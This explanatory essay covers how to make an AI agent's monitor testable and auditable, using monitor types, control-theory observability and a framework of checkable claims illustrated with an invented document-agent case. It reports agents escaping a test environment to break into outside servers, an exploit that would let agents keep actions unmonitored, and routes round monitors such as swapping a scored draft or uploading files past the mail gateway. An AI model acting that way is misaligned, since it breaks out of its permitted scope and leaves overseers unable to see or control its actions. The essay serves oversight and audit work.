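# Making an AI agent's monitoring component testable and observable for outside auditors

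## What a monitoring component is and what it means to audit one

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so its outputs take effect as actions, such as deleting a file, sending a message or making a payment. A monitoring component, or monitor, examines the agent's actions, text or internal states and returns a verdict on them. Depending on how the monitor is set up, the verdict may go into a log, raise an alert or stop the action. The team that builds a monitor usually also runs it and keeps its records. An outside reviewer is a person or body that judges the monitor and does not report to that team. To find out whether the monitor works, the reviewer therefore has to rely on evidence that the team controls.

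The need for monitoring has grown as agents have become able to do more. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that tools for taking action, such as changing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 to 65% by February 2026. It also cites an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

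### The agent loop and the harness

Suppose a firm gives its staff a document agent that is allowed to read one folder and email documents from it. An employee asks the agent to send a signed lease to a tenant. The software around the model, known as the harness, passes the model this request, the firm's standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model writes text that includes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as "read file" with a file name. The harness executes the call, appends the result to the transcript and passes the transcript back to the model. A turn or two later, the model writes another call, "send email", with a recipient, subject, body and attachment. The loop ends when the model writes an answer without a tool call.

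The model writes the email, but the email leaves the firm only when the harness executes the call. The firm places its monitor between these two steps. The monitor takes the drafted email x and returns a score s(x) between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious mail. The firm picks a threshold, say 0.8. If s(x) is above 0.8, the harness holds the email in a queue for a staff member to review; otherwise it sends the email. The harness also writes the log.

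This arrangement can fail in several places. The monitor can assign a low score to an email that leaks a client's file, or a high score to a harmless one. The log can omit the score, so nobody can later show what it was. The email can also reach the mail server by an unmonitored route, in which case the monitor's quality makes no difference.

Large laboratories have had this last kind of problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company later acknowledged that the incident began in cybersecurity evaluations where its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, then examined OpenAI's monitoring system from the inside. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring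 system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### Five kinds of monitor

The firm could compute s(x) in different ways, and the choice determines much of what an outsider can learn. A client or regulator with no special arrangement has only the firm's public documents and whatever emails they happened to receive.

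The simplest monitor is a fixed rule that the harness applies at the tool call, such as one that holds any email with an attachment if the recipient's address is not on an approved list. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe Aegis, a more elaborate system of this type that some of them built. Before a tool call executes, Aegis extracts all the text in the call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and checks it against policies the operator has configured. It then allows the call, blocks it, or marks it as pending and sends it to a human. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, much shorter than the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond.

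A pure rule gives the same verdict on the same call every time, and the firm can disclose it on a single page, but an outside auditor does not have access to it by default. The auditor may also have no history to consult. Nian and colleagues point out that AgentSpec, a language for writing such rules, keeps the agent's steps in memory and saves no durable audit record.

To build a trained classifier, the firm labels past emails as acceptable or unacceptable and fits a model that gives each new email a score. The classifier can catch leaks that an address list would miss, such as the wrong tenant's lease going to an approved address. But each score depends on a great many fitted numbers, so even an outsider who has the classifier's files must test it to learn how it behaves. By default, the outsider has neither the files nor the training examples, and notices at most that an email came late.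 Classifiers also cost money to run, and Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's finding that its real-time classifiers for policy violations can add over 20% to the cost of running the model.

The firm might instead give a second language model the email and the transcript that led to it, and ask for a score and a short explanation. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes this as a common approach already used by AI companies, third-party organisations and governments. The transcript may include the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a weak monitor does better with access to this text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), co-written by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommends monitoring it but warns that the technique misses some misbehaviour and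 may be fragile. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) also expects that technical and commercial pressures could end this opportunity to monitor agents' reasoning.

By default, outsiders can't see the monitor's instructions, the exact version of its model or the transcript. Some commercial providers return only a summary of the reasoning text, so the firm using them doesn't have the original either. The monitor's written explanation of its score is not guaranteed to describe what produced the score.

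A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, rather than on the text itself. It flags patterns that were associated with, for example, deception in its training data. Outsiders can't see the activations, and neither can a firm that rents a model over the internet, because the provider keeps them. So only the provider can run the probe, and the public learns how well it performs from the provider's own account.

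The simplest monitor is the agent itself. The harness can ask the model whether the email contains anything it should not, and treat the answer as the verdict. A model's statement about its own behaviour or reasons is called a self-report. Anyone who obtains a self-report can read it without special tools, which is not true of activations, but the evidence comes from the system under review.

Developers with large volumes of traffic combine these. OpenAI described its arrangement in a post of October 29, 2026, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* summarises. Probes screen activity first, set to accept false alarms so that they miss less. A language model then reviews the flagged activity and a random 5% of what the probes let through, reading the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it also finds something suspicious, an investigating agent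 reconstructs the events and can run code to examine evidence. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, go straight to the language-model reviewer because of how sensitive the probes are. According to Diario TI, on sensitive workloads an automated stage compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

The UK AI Security Institute lists a similar portfolio across developers and judges that it largely works on today's systems. The institute also cautions that the properties that make the portfolio work, such as reasoning in text, may not last. Monitoring therefore depends on the watched system's monitorability, which is the degree to which one can judge its behaviour from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. An excellent monitor can perform badly on an agent with low monitorability.

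### Controllability, observability and testability

To test a component, a tester must be able to give it chosen inputs and see what it does with them. Engineers call the first ability controllability and the second observability. Together they make up testability, which is how easily a tester can feed in chosen cases and compare the outputs with known right answers.

Both words come from control theory, where Rudolf Kalman introduced them in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960). For a linear system with n internal quantities, collected in a state x, the standard discrete-time form is

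x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t),  y(t) = C x(t),

where u stands for the inputs an operator can set and y for the instrument readings. The system is controllable if some finite sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. This holds exactly when the matrix made of the blocks B, AB, and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B has rank n, which means that no direction of the state lies beyond the reach of the inputs. The system is observable if a finite run of readings, with the inputs known, suffices to work out the starting state. The test is the same with C, CA, and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ stacked on top of one another: rank n means that every part of the state leaves some trace in the readings.

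Suppose the email monitor keeps two quantities, a suspicion level for the session and a count of emails it skipped when overloaded, but logs only the suspicion level. Then C is the row (1, 0), and if neither quantity affects the other, A is diagonal. The stacked matrix has a column of zeros, so its rank is 1, but observability requires rank 2. A reviewer therefore can't recover the number of skipped emails from the log, however long the log is.

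Software engineers adopted the terms "controllability" and "observability" in the 1990s. In *Testability of Software Components* (1991), Roy Freedman called for components to have both properties. A component is not observable in his sense if the same input gives different outputs on different occasions, because the output then depends on something hidden. It is not controllable if its specification allows an output that no input can produce. A monitor that scores the same email 0.3 in the morning and 0.9 in the afternoon is therefore not observable. Often this happens because the monitor also reads the preceding transcript, and declaring the transcript an input that the tester can set fixes the problem. Robert Binder's *Design for Testability in Object-Oriented Systems* (1994) made controllability and observability the two facets of testability.

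*Software Testability* (Jeffrey Voas and Keith Miller, 1995) defines testability differently, as the chance that an existing fault will cause a failure during testing. Components that map many different inputs to a few outputs, such as a monitor that returns only "hold" or "send", tend to hide their faults. With the threshold at 0.8, a bug that raises a harmless email's score from 0.2 to 0.6 doesn't change the output until someone lowers the threshold to 0.5. If the monitor also returns the score, a tester can see the bug immediately.

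How much of this a reviewer can use depends heavily on whether the monitor accepts input directly. If the firm's monitor is a separate program, the reviewer can submit a thousand prepared emails and collect a score for each without running the agent or sending anything. A monitor built into the model it watches can't be tested this way. To learn how a self-report handles a leak, the reviewer must first get the agent to leak something. If the agent declines, the reviewer has tested only the agent's conduct, not the monitor.

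A probe falls between these cases. The reviewer can run a prepared transcript through the model and read the probe's score, but the activations may differ from those produced when the model writes the same email unprompted. Updating the model can also change the activations the probe reads, so earlier results may no longer hold.

| Monitor | What a reviewer needs to submit a chosen email | What comes back |
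|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The rule and a made-up tool call | A decision, the same on every run |
| Trained classifier | The classifier's files, or permission to query it | A score |
| Second language model | Its instructions, its exact version and a full transcript | A score and an explanation, which may vary between runs |
| Probe | The agent's model, with access to activations | A score for the text the model processed |
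| Self-report | The agent, in the situation of interest | A statement whose truth needs separate evidence |

Testing the monitor separately is useful, but it doesn't check the monitor's connections to the rest of the system, and even a perfect scorer can't score emails that never reach it. The reviewer also needs some cases that run through the whole system. OpenAI ran a similar test when it replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident with its current monitors running. The replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their test environment, and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI chose the input and read the output itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared.

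### Observability is not yet auditability

Suppose the firm's monitor has passed its tests, but the day after an email goes out, the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. Nian and colleagues start from nearly the same case. Someone has to establish what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. The words for this work overlap a good deal in ordinary speech, but the differences between them matter.

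Monitoring means judging an agent's actions as they occur or soon after. OpenAI distinguishes it from alignment, which makes harmful actions less likely, and from security measures, which limit what a system can access or affect. Observability is how much one can infer about a component's internal state and activity from its outputs. In the software industry, the word also refers to products that collect traces and display dashboards, and Nian and colleagues mean these products when they say observability is not enough. A dashboard may show every prompt and tool name but omit who approved an email, what class of data it carried, and whether anyone has since altered the record.

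They call a system auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for a reviewer to decide whether a stated policy was followed. They divide auditability into five dimensions, from the recording of actions to the integrity of the evidence. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the behaviour, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility. The goal is accountability, which means that an auditor can reach those findings. In the example of the complaint about the email, a log of the draft, the score, the threshold and the approval, kept in a form the firm cannot edit unnoticed, is part of auditability, and examining that log is auditing.

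The word "trustworthy" is the largest departure from Kalman. Control theory in its basic form allows for noisy instruments, but not for the possibility that the system under study has rewritten the readings. An auditor has to consider that possibility because the firm being audited normally runs the harness that writes the log. Even a log that reveals every internal quantity of the monitor is poor audit evidence if the firm's engineers can edit the database that stores it.

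Nian and colleagues grant that blocking a bad email matters a great deal, but argue that a blocked action still needs an explanation, an allowed one a trace, and a human override a record of where it came from. That seems right, and blocking and recording conflict less than one might expect, because the point where the harness can stop an email is also a good point to record it. Srikumar and Nguyen raise a more serious worry, arguing that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool use becomes impractical for something like a bank's client onboarding. The 8.3 milliseconds reported for Aegis does not answer them, since it measures delay per call and leaves out storage and human review. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not yet carried out a complete audit on a single deployed system, though their distinctions are useful whether or not the practice turns out to be practical.

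### Three moments of review

A reviewer can examine the monitor before deployment, during operation or after an incident. Nian and colleagues match these stages with three classes of mechanism, which they call detect, enforce and recover. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, uses a similar division in its subtitle, which refers to systems becoming harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

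Before deployment, the reviewer has code, configuration and test results. For the document agent, a scan of the code might show that the function that sends email writes no structured log entry, or that nothing in it allows for human approval. Such a finding identifies a question that nobody will be able to answer if a leak occurs, though it does not prove that one will. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source agent projects that found 617 security findings, 64% of them involving tool functions that accept unchecked input from the model. They treat the figure as a sign that the stricter demands of auditing also go unmet. This inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect and comes from their own scanner.

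During operation, the harness can intercept the email, obtain the verdict, wait for approval where the firm requires it, and record the email, the verdict and any approval. Only then can anyone both see the live action and create protected evidence of it. But a record made at the tool call tends to show which component sent the email more reliably than it shows the chain of requests and delegations behind it.

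After an incident, the reviewer works from whatever records survive. If the firm kept a protected record, the reviewer can follow the email from request to delivery. The reviewer has only fragments if someone forwarded the agent's output into a ticketing system that stripped its metadata, or if the firm, the model provider and the mail host each hold part of the trace and do not share it. The reviewer may be able to reconstruct some of the sequence from those fragments, but cannot recover a score that the harness never recorded.

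## Writing a requirement that an outsider can check

Before anyone can audit the document agent's monitor, the firm must state what the monitor does in terms that an auditor could confirm or refute from records. AI companies often fail to do this even in public documents. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury tried to verify 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only what the developer had released alongside each claim. Only about 13 of the claims (21%) were directly verifiable on a six-field rubric made for the purpose. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol and lack of access to the material behind the evaluation. Chaudhury offers this as a proof of concept, and the claims concern models rather than monitors, but a firm describing its agent can easily make the same mistakes.

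The statement "the agent is monitored" would be true if the monitor scored one email in a hundred, or if it scored all of them and nobody ever opened the queue of held mail. A reviewer who found a thousand unscored emails couldn't call the statement false, because the firm never committed to scoring them.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses the exact-sounding sentence "A person approves every external email" as a running example of a claim that nobody can check as it stands. It leaves open whether a click in a chat window counts as approval, whether one approval can cover ten emails, which months the rule covers, and where the approvals are recorded. If a reviewer finds an email with no approval on file, the firm can reply that the approval happened in the chat, or that the rule came into force a week later.

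### The four elements of an auditable claim

Zhao, who also co-wrote the framework of Nian and colleagues, calls a claim about an AI agent auditable when it specifies four things:

1. the policy and its version;
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers;
3. the records needed to settle it, which a reviewer must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
4. the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict.

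The policy version matters because firms edit their policies, and an email that broke a rule in March may satisfy it in April. The specified actions and period define what the policy under audit applies to. Without them, a reviewer can't tell when they have looked at everything.

The record writer is the system or party that creates an entry and could have altered it or left it out. A list of approvals is weak evidence if the agent wrote it, and much stronger if it comes from a server the agent can't modify.

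All four elements have to be in place before anyone reads the records, because otherwise either side could adjust the rule after seeing which verdict it would give. The statement "Our agent is safe" fails at this stage, however many logs are available.

Zhao adapts the definition from accountancy. Accountants who vouch for something other than a company's historical accounts, such as a sustainability report, work under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Before accepting the job, they ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the necessary evidence. Under *SAAEPS 1* (2018), from South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, they also ask whether the engagement has a rational purpose and an appropriate subject matter. The accountancy firm MHA lists five characteristics of suitable criteria: relevance, completeness,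 reliability, neutrality and comprehension. "The agent is monitored" fails at least on reliability, because two competent reviewers could apply it to the same records and disagree. In Zhao's version, the policy is the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence.

Zhao also takes the distinction between occurrence and completeness from ISA 315, a standard for audits of financial statements. Occurrence means that the events in a record happened, and completeness means that the record contains every event. An approval log can therefore meet the occurrence requirement but still be incomplete, if every approval it lists took place but others are missing.

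Zhao leaves out materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence, and doesn't present the resulting verdicts as professional assurance opinions. The first two omissions make the method stricter than ordinary auditing. A financial auditor can approve accounts that contain small errors, but under Zhao's rule one bad email among 10,000 disproves a claim about every email, just as 5,000 would. A firm that accepts one bad email in 10,000 should write that rate into its claim. A reviewer who samples 300 emails at random and finds no violation can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%, but can't conclude that every email complies.

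### Three verdicts, and why one of them is "undecidable"

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every in-scope action meets a policy. The claim is *contradicted* when the records establish that an authentic in-scope action violated the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is *supported* when the evidence shows that the records captured every in-scope action and that each action met the policy. Otherwise, the claim is *undecidable*, and the reviewer must name the missing record.

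Nian and colleagues had already called a single action "undecidable" if its record lacks a field that the policy depends on. Claims about many actions can also be undecidable because some actions may have left no record. Zhao proves a short lemma about this.

A world is one possible complete history of the month, including any records it left behind. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. In one world, the agent sent emails a and b, both with valid approvals. In another, it also sent a third email, c, which nobody approved and which the harness left out of the log. The agent's log lists only a and b in both worlds.

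A rule that reads only this log receives the same input in both worlds, so it must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the world with c and "contradicted" in the world without it, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable". This is true however long the log is and however clever the reviewer is. The same problem arose with the count of skipped emails that never reached the monitor's log, where different internal states gave identical readings.

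Soundness is a demanding standard because it requires a rule that never errs. A reviewer could reasonably add that a hidden third email seems unlikely, but should say that this judgement is based on something other than the log, such as confidence in the firm's engineers.

A reviewer can tell the two worlds apart using a record of the same actions kept by a system outside the agent's control. For example, if all external mail passes through a gateway run by another team, the gateway's log contains c in only one of the worlds. That entry shows only that c was sent, so the reviewer also needs a complete log of approvals to show that nobody approved it.

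Given both logs, a single email with no logged approval contradicts the claim. Zhao's model assumes that independent writers accurately record what passes through them, and that the agent and its team may omit actions but never invent them. So the email exists in every world that fits the records. A complete approval log would contain any approval that covered the email, and there is none. The claim is therefore false in all of those worlds, and further records about other emails can't change that.

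Support is harder to obtain because the reviewer has to rule out the possibility of an unrecorded violation. If the only records come from the agent and its team, they could have left out a bad email, so by the same lemma, no sound rule can return "supported" on those records. Support requires independent records that would reveal any violation, but even these may not be enough, because the gateway also has to be one that no email can bypass.

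In Zhao's example, the independent writers are other teams in the same firm. They are separate from the agent and the people who run it, but an outside reviewer who worries that the whole firm might slant the evidence will want a writer outside the firm.

### The March emails

Zhao applies the method to a firm with a similar document agent. The records were invented for teaching, without running an agent. The firm's authorization server issues each permission as a signed *grant*. Its mail gateway computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) of every attachment it delivers.

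Policy P-7, version 3, requires a grant for each email with an attachment that goes outside the firm. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email is sent. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count. One grant can list several documents for one recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once. The auditable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 met this version of P-7. The relevant records are the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants and the gateway's log of deliveries.

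This claim is narrower than "a person approves every external email". Emails without attachments are out of scope, so the agent could paste a confidential paragraph into the body of a message without affecting the verdict. Zhao openly says that the claim is narrower, but a less careful firm might not, so a reviewer should compare the rewritten claim with what the firm has told its clients.

In State A, the reviewer has only the configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain, although the agent's task involves a single outside lawyer. That mismatch may be a reason to tighten the permissions, but a configuration doesn't record emails, so the reviewer can't determine whether the March claim is true.

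State B concerns one email, tx-19, and all three records agree on it. The server logged at 10:02:11 that the user Alvarez approved grant g-5531 for one recipient and hash. The agent cited that grant in its log at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged delivery to the same recipient with a matching hash at 10:02:15. This email met P-7, but the March claim lacks support because the reviewer still has to match every other delivery in the same way.

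State C adds tx-23, an email the agent sent to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface under Alvarez's name but cites no grant. The gateway logged the delivery with a matching hash. The server's log is complete for the period when anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers the email, so the records contradict the March claim.

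In State D, the agent's log entry for the email tx-31 cites no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. No surviving record contains a grant for either tx-31 or tx-23, but the verdict on tx-31 is undecidable because the lost log may have contained one. Zhao says that reporting a violation here would be an error, and that the lost log is a separate record-keeping finding. The verdicts on the two emails differ only because the server's log is complete for tx-23. If the firm had lost the log for an hour in which someone could have approved tx-23, the verdict on that email would be undecidable too.

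This creates an awkward incentive, because a firm that loses the right log escapes a "contradicted" verdict. Reporting the loss separately reduces the benefit, and so does naming the missing record in the verdict. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is silent, and poses it as a discussion question. A client could settle it by contract, for instance by treating a missing approval log as a breach. (Zhao's State E, in which a validly signed agent log omits an email that the gateway recorded, concerns the trustworthiness of logs.)

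### Why a click in the agent's window is not an approval

The verdict on tx-23 holds even though the log contains a confirmation with a user's name and a time, because the agent's own software displayed the question, received the click and wrote the entry. The window might have asked "Send the summary to counsel?" while the tool call carried the press address. The harness might have attached a click meant for an earlier email to this one, or a bug might have written the confirmation when nobody was at the keyboard. In each case, the agent's log could look the same as if Alvarez had read the address and agreed to it.

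Zhao proves a general version of this. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each action together with the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient and the file. If the independent records don't show such an approval for some action, no sound rule can return "supported". The proof uses a twin world in which nobody gave the approval but every record is the same, and then applies the lemma.

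A grant avoids the problem because the agent writes neither of the two records being compared. The person signs in to the authorization server and approves the request there, and the server stores the recipient and the hash. The gateway then hashes whatever leaves the firm. If the agent changes the address or alters the file after approval, the two records no longer match. Companies use a similar control when they have one person approve a payment and another make it.

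Technical standards are moving in this direction. In *AI-Auth*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), Kasselman (2026) applies OAuth, a widely used system for delegating permissions, to AI agents. Under the draft, confirmations an agent collects during a task "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent has to tie them to a grant from the authorization server, for example by triggering a push notification that the user answers in an authenticator app. Kasselman concedes that the suggested protocol fits poorly when the need for confirmation arises in the middle of a task, which is when an agent tends to ask.

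Other proposals bind the approval more tightly to the action. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) describes a signed record that commits to the exact bytes of the authorised request before it goes out, paired with a record of what the system dispatched. In the IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), the user confirms a proposal at the authorization server, which only then issues the token. Another IETF draft, on audit architecture, states that auditing an agent requires linking intent, delegation, authorization and execution, while existing mechanisms often capture isolated events. All of these are drafts, and Munoz's comes from a vendor, so they show what engineers think is feasible rather than what firms do.

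Even a perfect grant can't show what Alvarez understood, and someone who approves forty requests in a morning may have read none of them. Requiring separate approval for every email could make this worse by encouraging automation bias, the tendency to go along with whatever a machine proposes. Zhao therefore prefers a single grant for a limited batch, which is still checkable. The verdict on tx-23 shows that the email broke P-7, which required a grant regardless of what anyone intended. It doesn't show whether Alvarez intended to send the document.

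### Two claims about the monitor

P-7 concerns approval, and a firm could satisfy it without a monitor. The same form works for claims about the monitor. The table gives two such claims for the firm's email monitor, with invented names and numbers. One is about coverage, meaning whether the monitor received everything it should have, and the other is about performance.

| | Coverage | Performance |
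|---|---|---|
| Claim | Monitor version 3 scored every external email the agent sent in March before delivery | On test set T-1, monitor version 3 passes at most 5% of leaks and holds at most 2% of harmless emails |
| Policy and version | Monitoring policy M-1, version 1 | Labelling rules for T-1, version 1; threshold 0.8 |
| Actions and period | External emails from the agent, 1–31 March 2026 | 2,000 test emails, 400 of them leaks, in one run on a stated date |
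| Records and writers | Score log (the monitor, as a separate service); delivery log (the mail gateway) | Emails and labels (an outside laboratory); scores (the reviewer who runs the test) |
| Contradicted if | A delivered email has no earlier version 3 score in a complete score log | More than 20 leaks pass, or the monitor holds more than 32 harmless emails |
| Supported if | Every delivery in a complete gateway log has such a score | Both counts are within their limits |
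| Out of reach | Whether the scores were right | Whether real leaks resemble the test leaks |

The coverage claim has the same weak point as the approval claim. If the score log doesn't identify the exact email, the harness could submit a harmless draft, receive a score of 0.1 and then send a different email. The log should therefore store, with each score, a hash of the recipient, subject, body and attachment, so that the gateway can compare it with the email it delivers.

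Who records the score also matters. In the firm's original set-up, the harness writes the log. A harness that never called the monitor could write 0.1 and leave the same entry as one that called it and received 0.1, so by the lemma's reasoning the harness's log can't support the claim. The firm can run the monitor as a separate service that signs its scores, and configure the gateway to refuse any agent email without a signed score. The gateway's record then shows that a score existed before delivery. If the monitor skips emails when overloaded and the gateway delivers them anyway, they appear in the delivery log without a score, and the claim correctly fails.

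A reviewer who distrusts the monitor's team can rescore a sample of stored emails with version 3 and compare the results with the log. This works well for a fixed rule but less well for a language model whose scores vary between runs. The label "version 3" must also always refer to the same monitor. If the monitor is a language model the firm rents, the provider might update it without changing its name, so the log needs to include the provider's exact version identifier as well as the firm's instructions and settings.

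The performance claim needs its limit on false alarms because a monitor could avoid passing any leaks by holding every email. The decision rule can handle incomplete results. Suppose the harmless emails are within their limit, 12 leaks passed, and the test run lost the scores for 6 others. At most 18 leaks passed, so the claim is still supported. If the run lost 9 scores, the true number is between 12 and 21. The claim could then be true or false given the records, so the verdict is undecidable.

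Naming the test set also lets a reviewer check how results vary within it. Zhao gives the example of CatchBench, a benchmark Zhao helped build to test methods for spotting agents with more permissions than their task needs. It covers 1,187 configurations from six sources. A combination of five rules had an overall F1 of 0.654, compared with 0.601 for flagging every configuration. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower it. On individual sources, the five rules ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two of the six they did slightly worse than flagging everything. The 0.961 is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that read only the order of the declarations scored 1.000 on that source. A firm reporting its monitor's miss rate should likewise give results for each source of test emails and compare them with those of a trivial monitor.

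### Six common claims and what stays out of reach

Zhao applies the method to six claims that operators commonly make.

| Claim | What would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Identifiers of the model, tools and controls in the run records match those in force | That the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
| Every external action is logged | The agent's log matches, in both directions, an independent record that every such action must reach | That no action bypassed every recorded path |
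| A person approves every external transmission | A user-approved grant covers each action and its arguments and was valid at the time | What the approver understood; legal responsibility |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy text in force, applied to the action and approval records | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and hash chains checked against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds; completeness tested against a record the agent doesn't write | That the log is tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
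| Our evaluation shows the agent catches excess permissions | A named version, a comparison with a trivial baseline for each data source, and a repeatable run | Whether the result transfers to a new deployment or data source |

Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, covers documentation for datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work. A firm could truthfully claim to have followed it without describing its approval step or its monitor, which determine whether an email goes out.

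The claim about logging depends on which routes the second writer monitors. If the document agent also has a tool for running code, it could upload the lease to a website instead of emailing it, and the mail gateway wouldn't record the transfer. A reviewer should list the ways an action can reach outside the firm before relying on any one gateway. No evidence can fully support the claim about tamper-proof logs. Signatures and outside checkpoints can expose changes to existing entries, but they can't reveal an event that was never logged.

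The claim about following a policy is the most important one for the monitor. The method handles structural rules, which a machine can check against fields in a record. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule that a certain tool requires prior user approval. They list semantic rules, such as a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer, as an open problem. An auditor can't tell from a recipient and a hash whether a letter describes someone so specifically that a neighbour would recognise them, and even if the full text is stored, someone still has to interpret it.

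A firm can replace a semantic rule with a structural one, such as forbidding the agent to send any file from a folder labelled confidential. A reviewer can check this rule, but it misses identifying details in files outside those folders. Alternatively, the firm can give the semantic judgement to a monitor and make the two claims about coverage and performance. If both are supported, a reviewer knows that the monitor examined every email and how often it missed leaks on a test. This is valuable evidence, but it doesn't establish that no email in March disclosed identifying information.

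The lemma and the results that follow from it are matters of logic and need no experiment once one accepts the model. But nobody has shown that reviewers using the worksheet reach correct verdicts with reasonable effort, and Zhao acknowledges that the method is untested. The paper proposes a trial in which researchers plant known violations, keep complete reference records, and then delete fields, whole records or the independent log before giving the evidence to reviewers. The researchers would count correct verdicts, correct uses of "undecidable" and false findings of violation, and time each check. The false findings would be particularly informative because, as State D shows, a reviewer could easily mistake a lost approval for one that never existed.

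## Deciding what the log must record

When the firm lost an hour of its approval log, the reviewer could identify the missing record, but nobody could recover it. A field the harness never wrote is just as hard to recover, and the firm is less likely to notice that it is missing. So the firm has to decide what the log will contain before the agent sends its first email.

Nian and colleagues derive what the log must record from the finding an auditor hopes to reach. That finding states what action was taken, in what context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and how well the supporting record is protected. Each part needs its own kind of evidence, which gives the five dimensions of auditability.

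### Five dimensions and ten metrics

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate (ACR): share of in-scope actions that left any entry. Record fidelity (RF): average share of required fields that survive for those actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage (LPC): share of phases visible in the log. Gap burden (GB): total length of the phases that are not |
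| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Structural policy decidability rate (SPDR): share of policies that the log can settle. Audit detection latency (ADL): delay between a violation and the moment the log can reveal it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness (AC): share of actions with a full chain of responsibility. Attribution chain depth (ACD): average length of the chain recovered |
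| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Integrity strength (IS): a level from 0 to 3. Verification cost (VC): time needed to verify the whole record |

The formulas use a few sets. S is the set of in-scope actions. For an action s, F(s) is the set of fields needed to reconstruct what the action did, and R(s) is the set of fields about s that a reviewer can recover from all the log's entries together. C is the part of S for which R(s) contains at least one field. Then

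ACR = |C| / |S|

RF = (1/|C|) Σ |F(s) ∩ R(s)| / |F(s)|, summed over the actions in C

LPC = (number of observed phases) / (number of phases)

GB = Σ (length of each unobserved phase), in steps or in time

SPDR = (number of policies with a verdict of "comply" or "violate") / (number of policies)

ADL = (time the violation becomes detectable) − (time of the violation)

AC = (number of actions in S with a complete chain) / |S|

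ACD = (1/|S|) Σ (length of the recovered chain), summed over the actions in S.

A log can score well on ACR and badly on RF. If the harness records only "send email called" for each email, ACR is 1 and RF is close to 0. The reviewer then knows how many emails went out, but not where they went.

A phase is an unbroken run of steps of the same kind. Suppose the monitor scores the agent's first draft of an email at 0.91 and the harness holds it. The agent spends 12 steps rewriting the draft, the new version scores 0.34, and the harness sends it. The six phases are drafting, scoring, holding, rewriting, scoring again and sending. If the log shows only the last two, LPC is 2/6, or about 0.33. If the first three phases took one step each, GB is 15 steps. The reviewer sees only an email with a low score. A reviewer who saw the full sequence would want to know whether the agent had removed a client's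 data or just reworded the email until it passed.

The chain of responsibility runs from whatever executed the action back to whoever started it, for example from the mail tool to the agent to the employee. The metrics count only unbroken links starting from the executor. If a log records the tool and the employee but not the agent between them, the recovered chain has length one. If 30 of 40 emails have all three links, six have the first two and four have none, AC is 0.75 and ACD is 2.55. Aegis records the immediate executor and the session but only part of the chain above them.

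Integrity strength is 0 for a log that someone can edit without being detected, 1 for an append-only log, 2 for a hash-chained log and 3 for a signed log.

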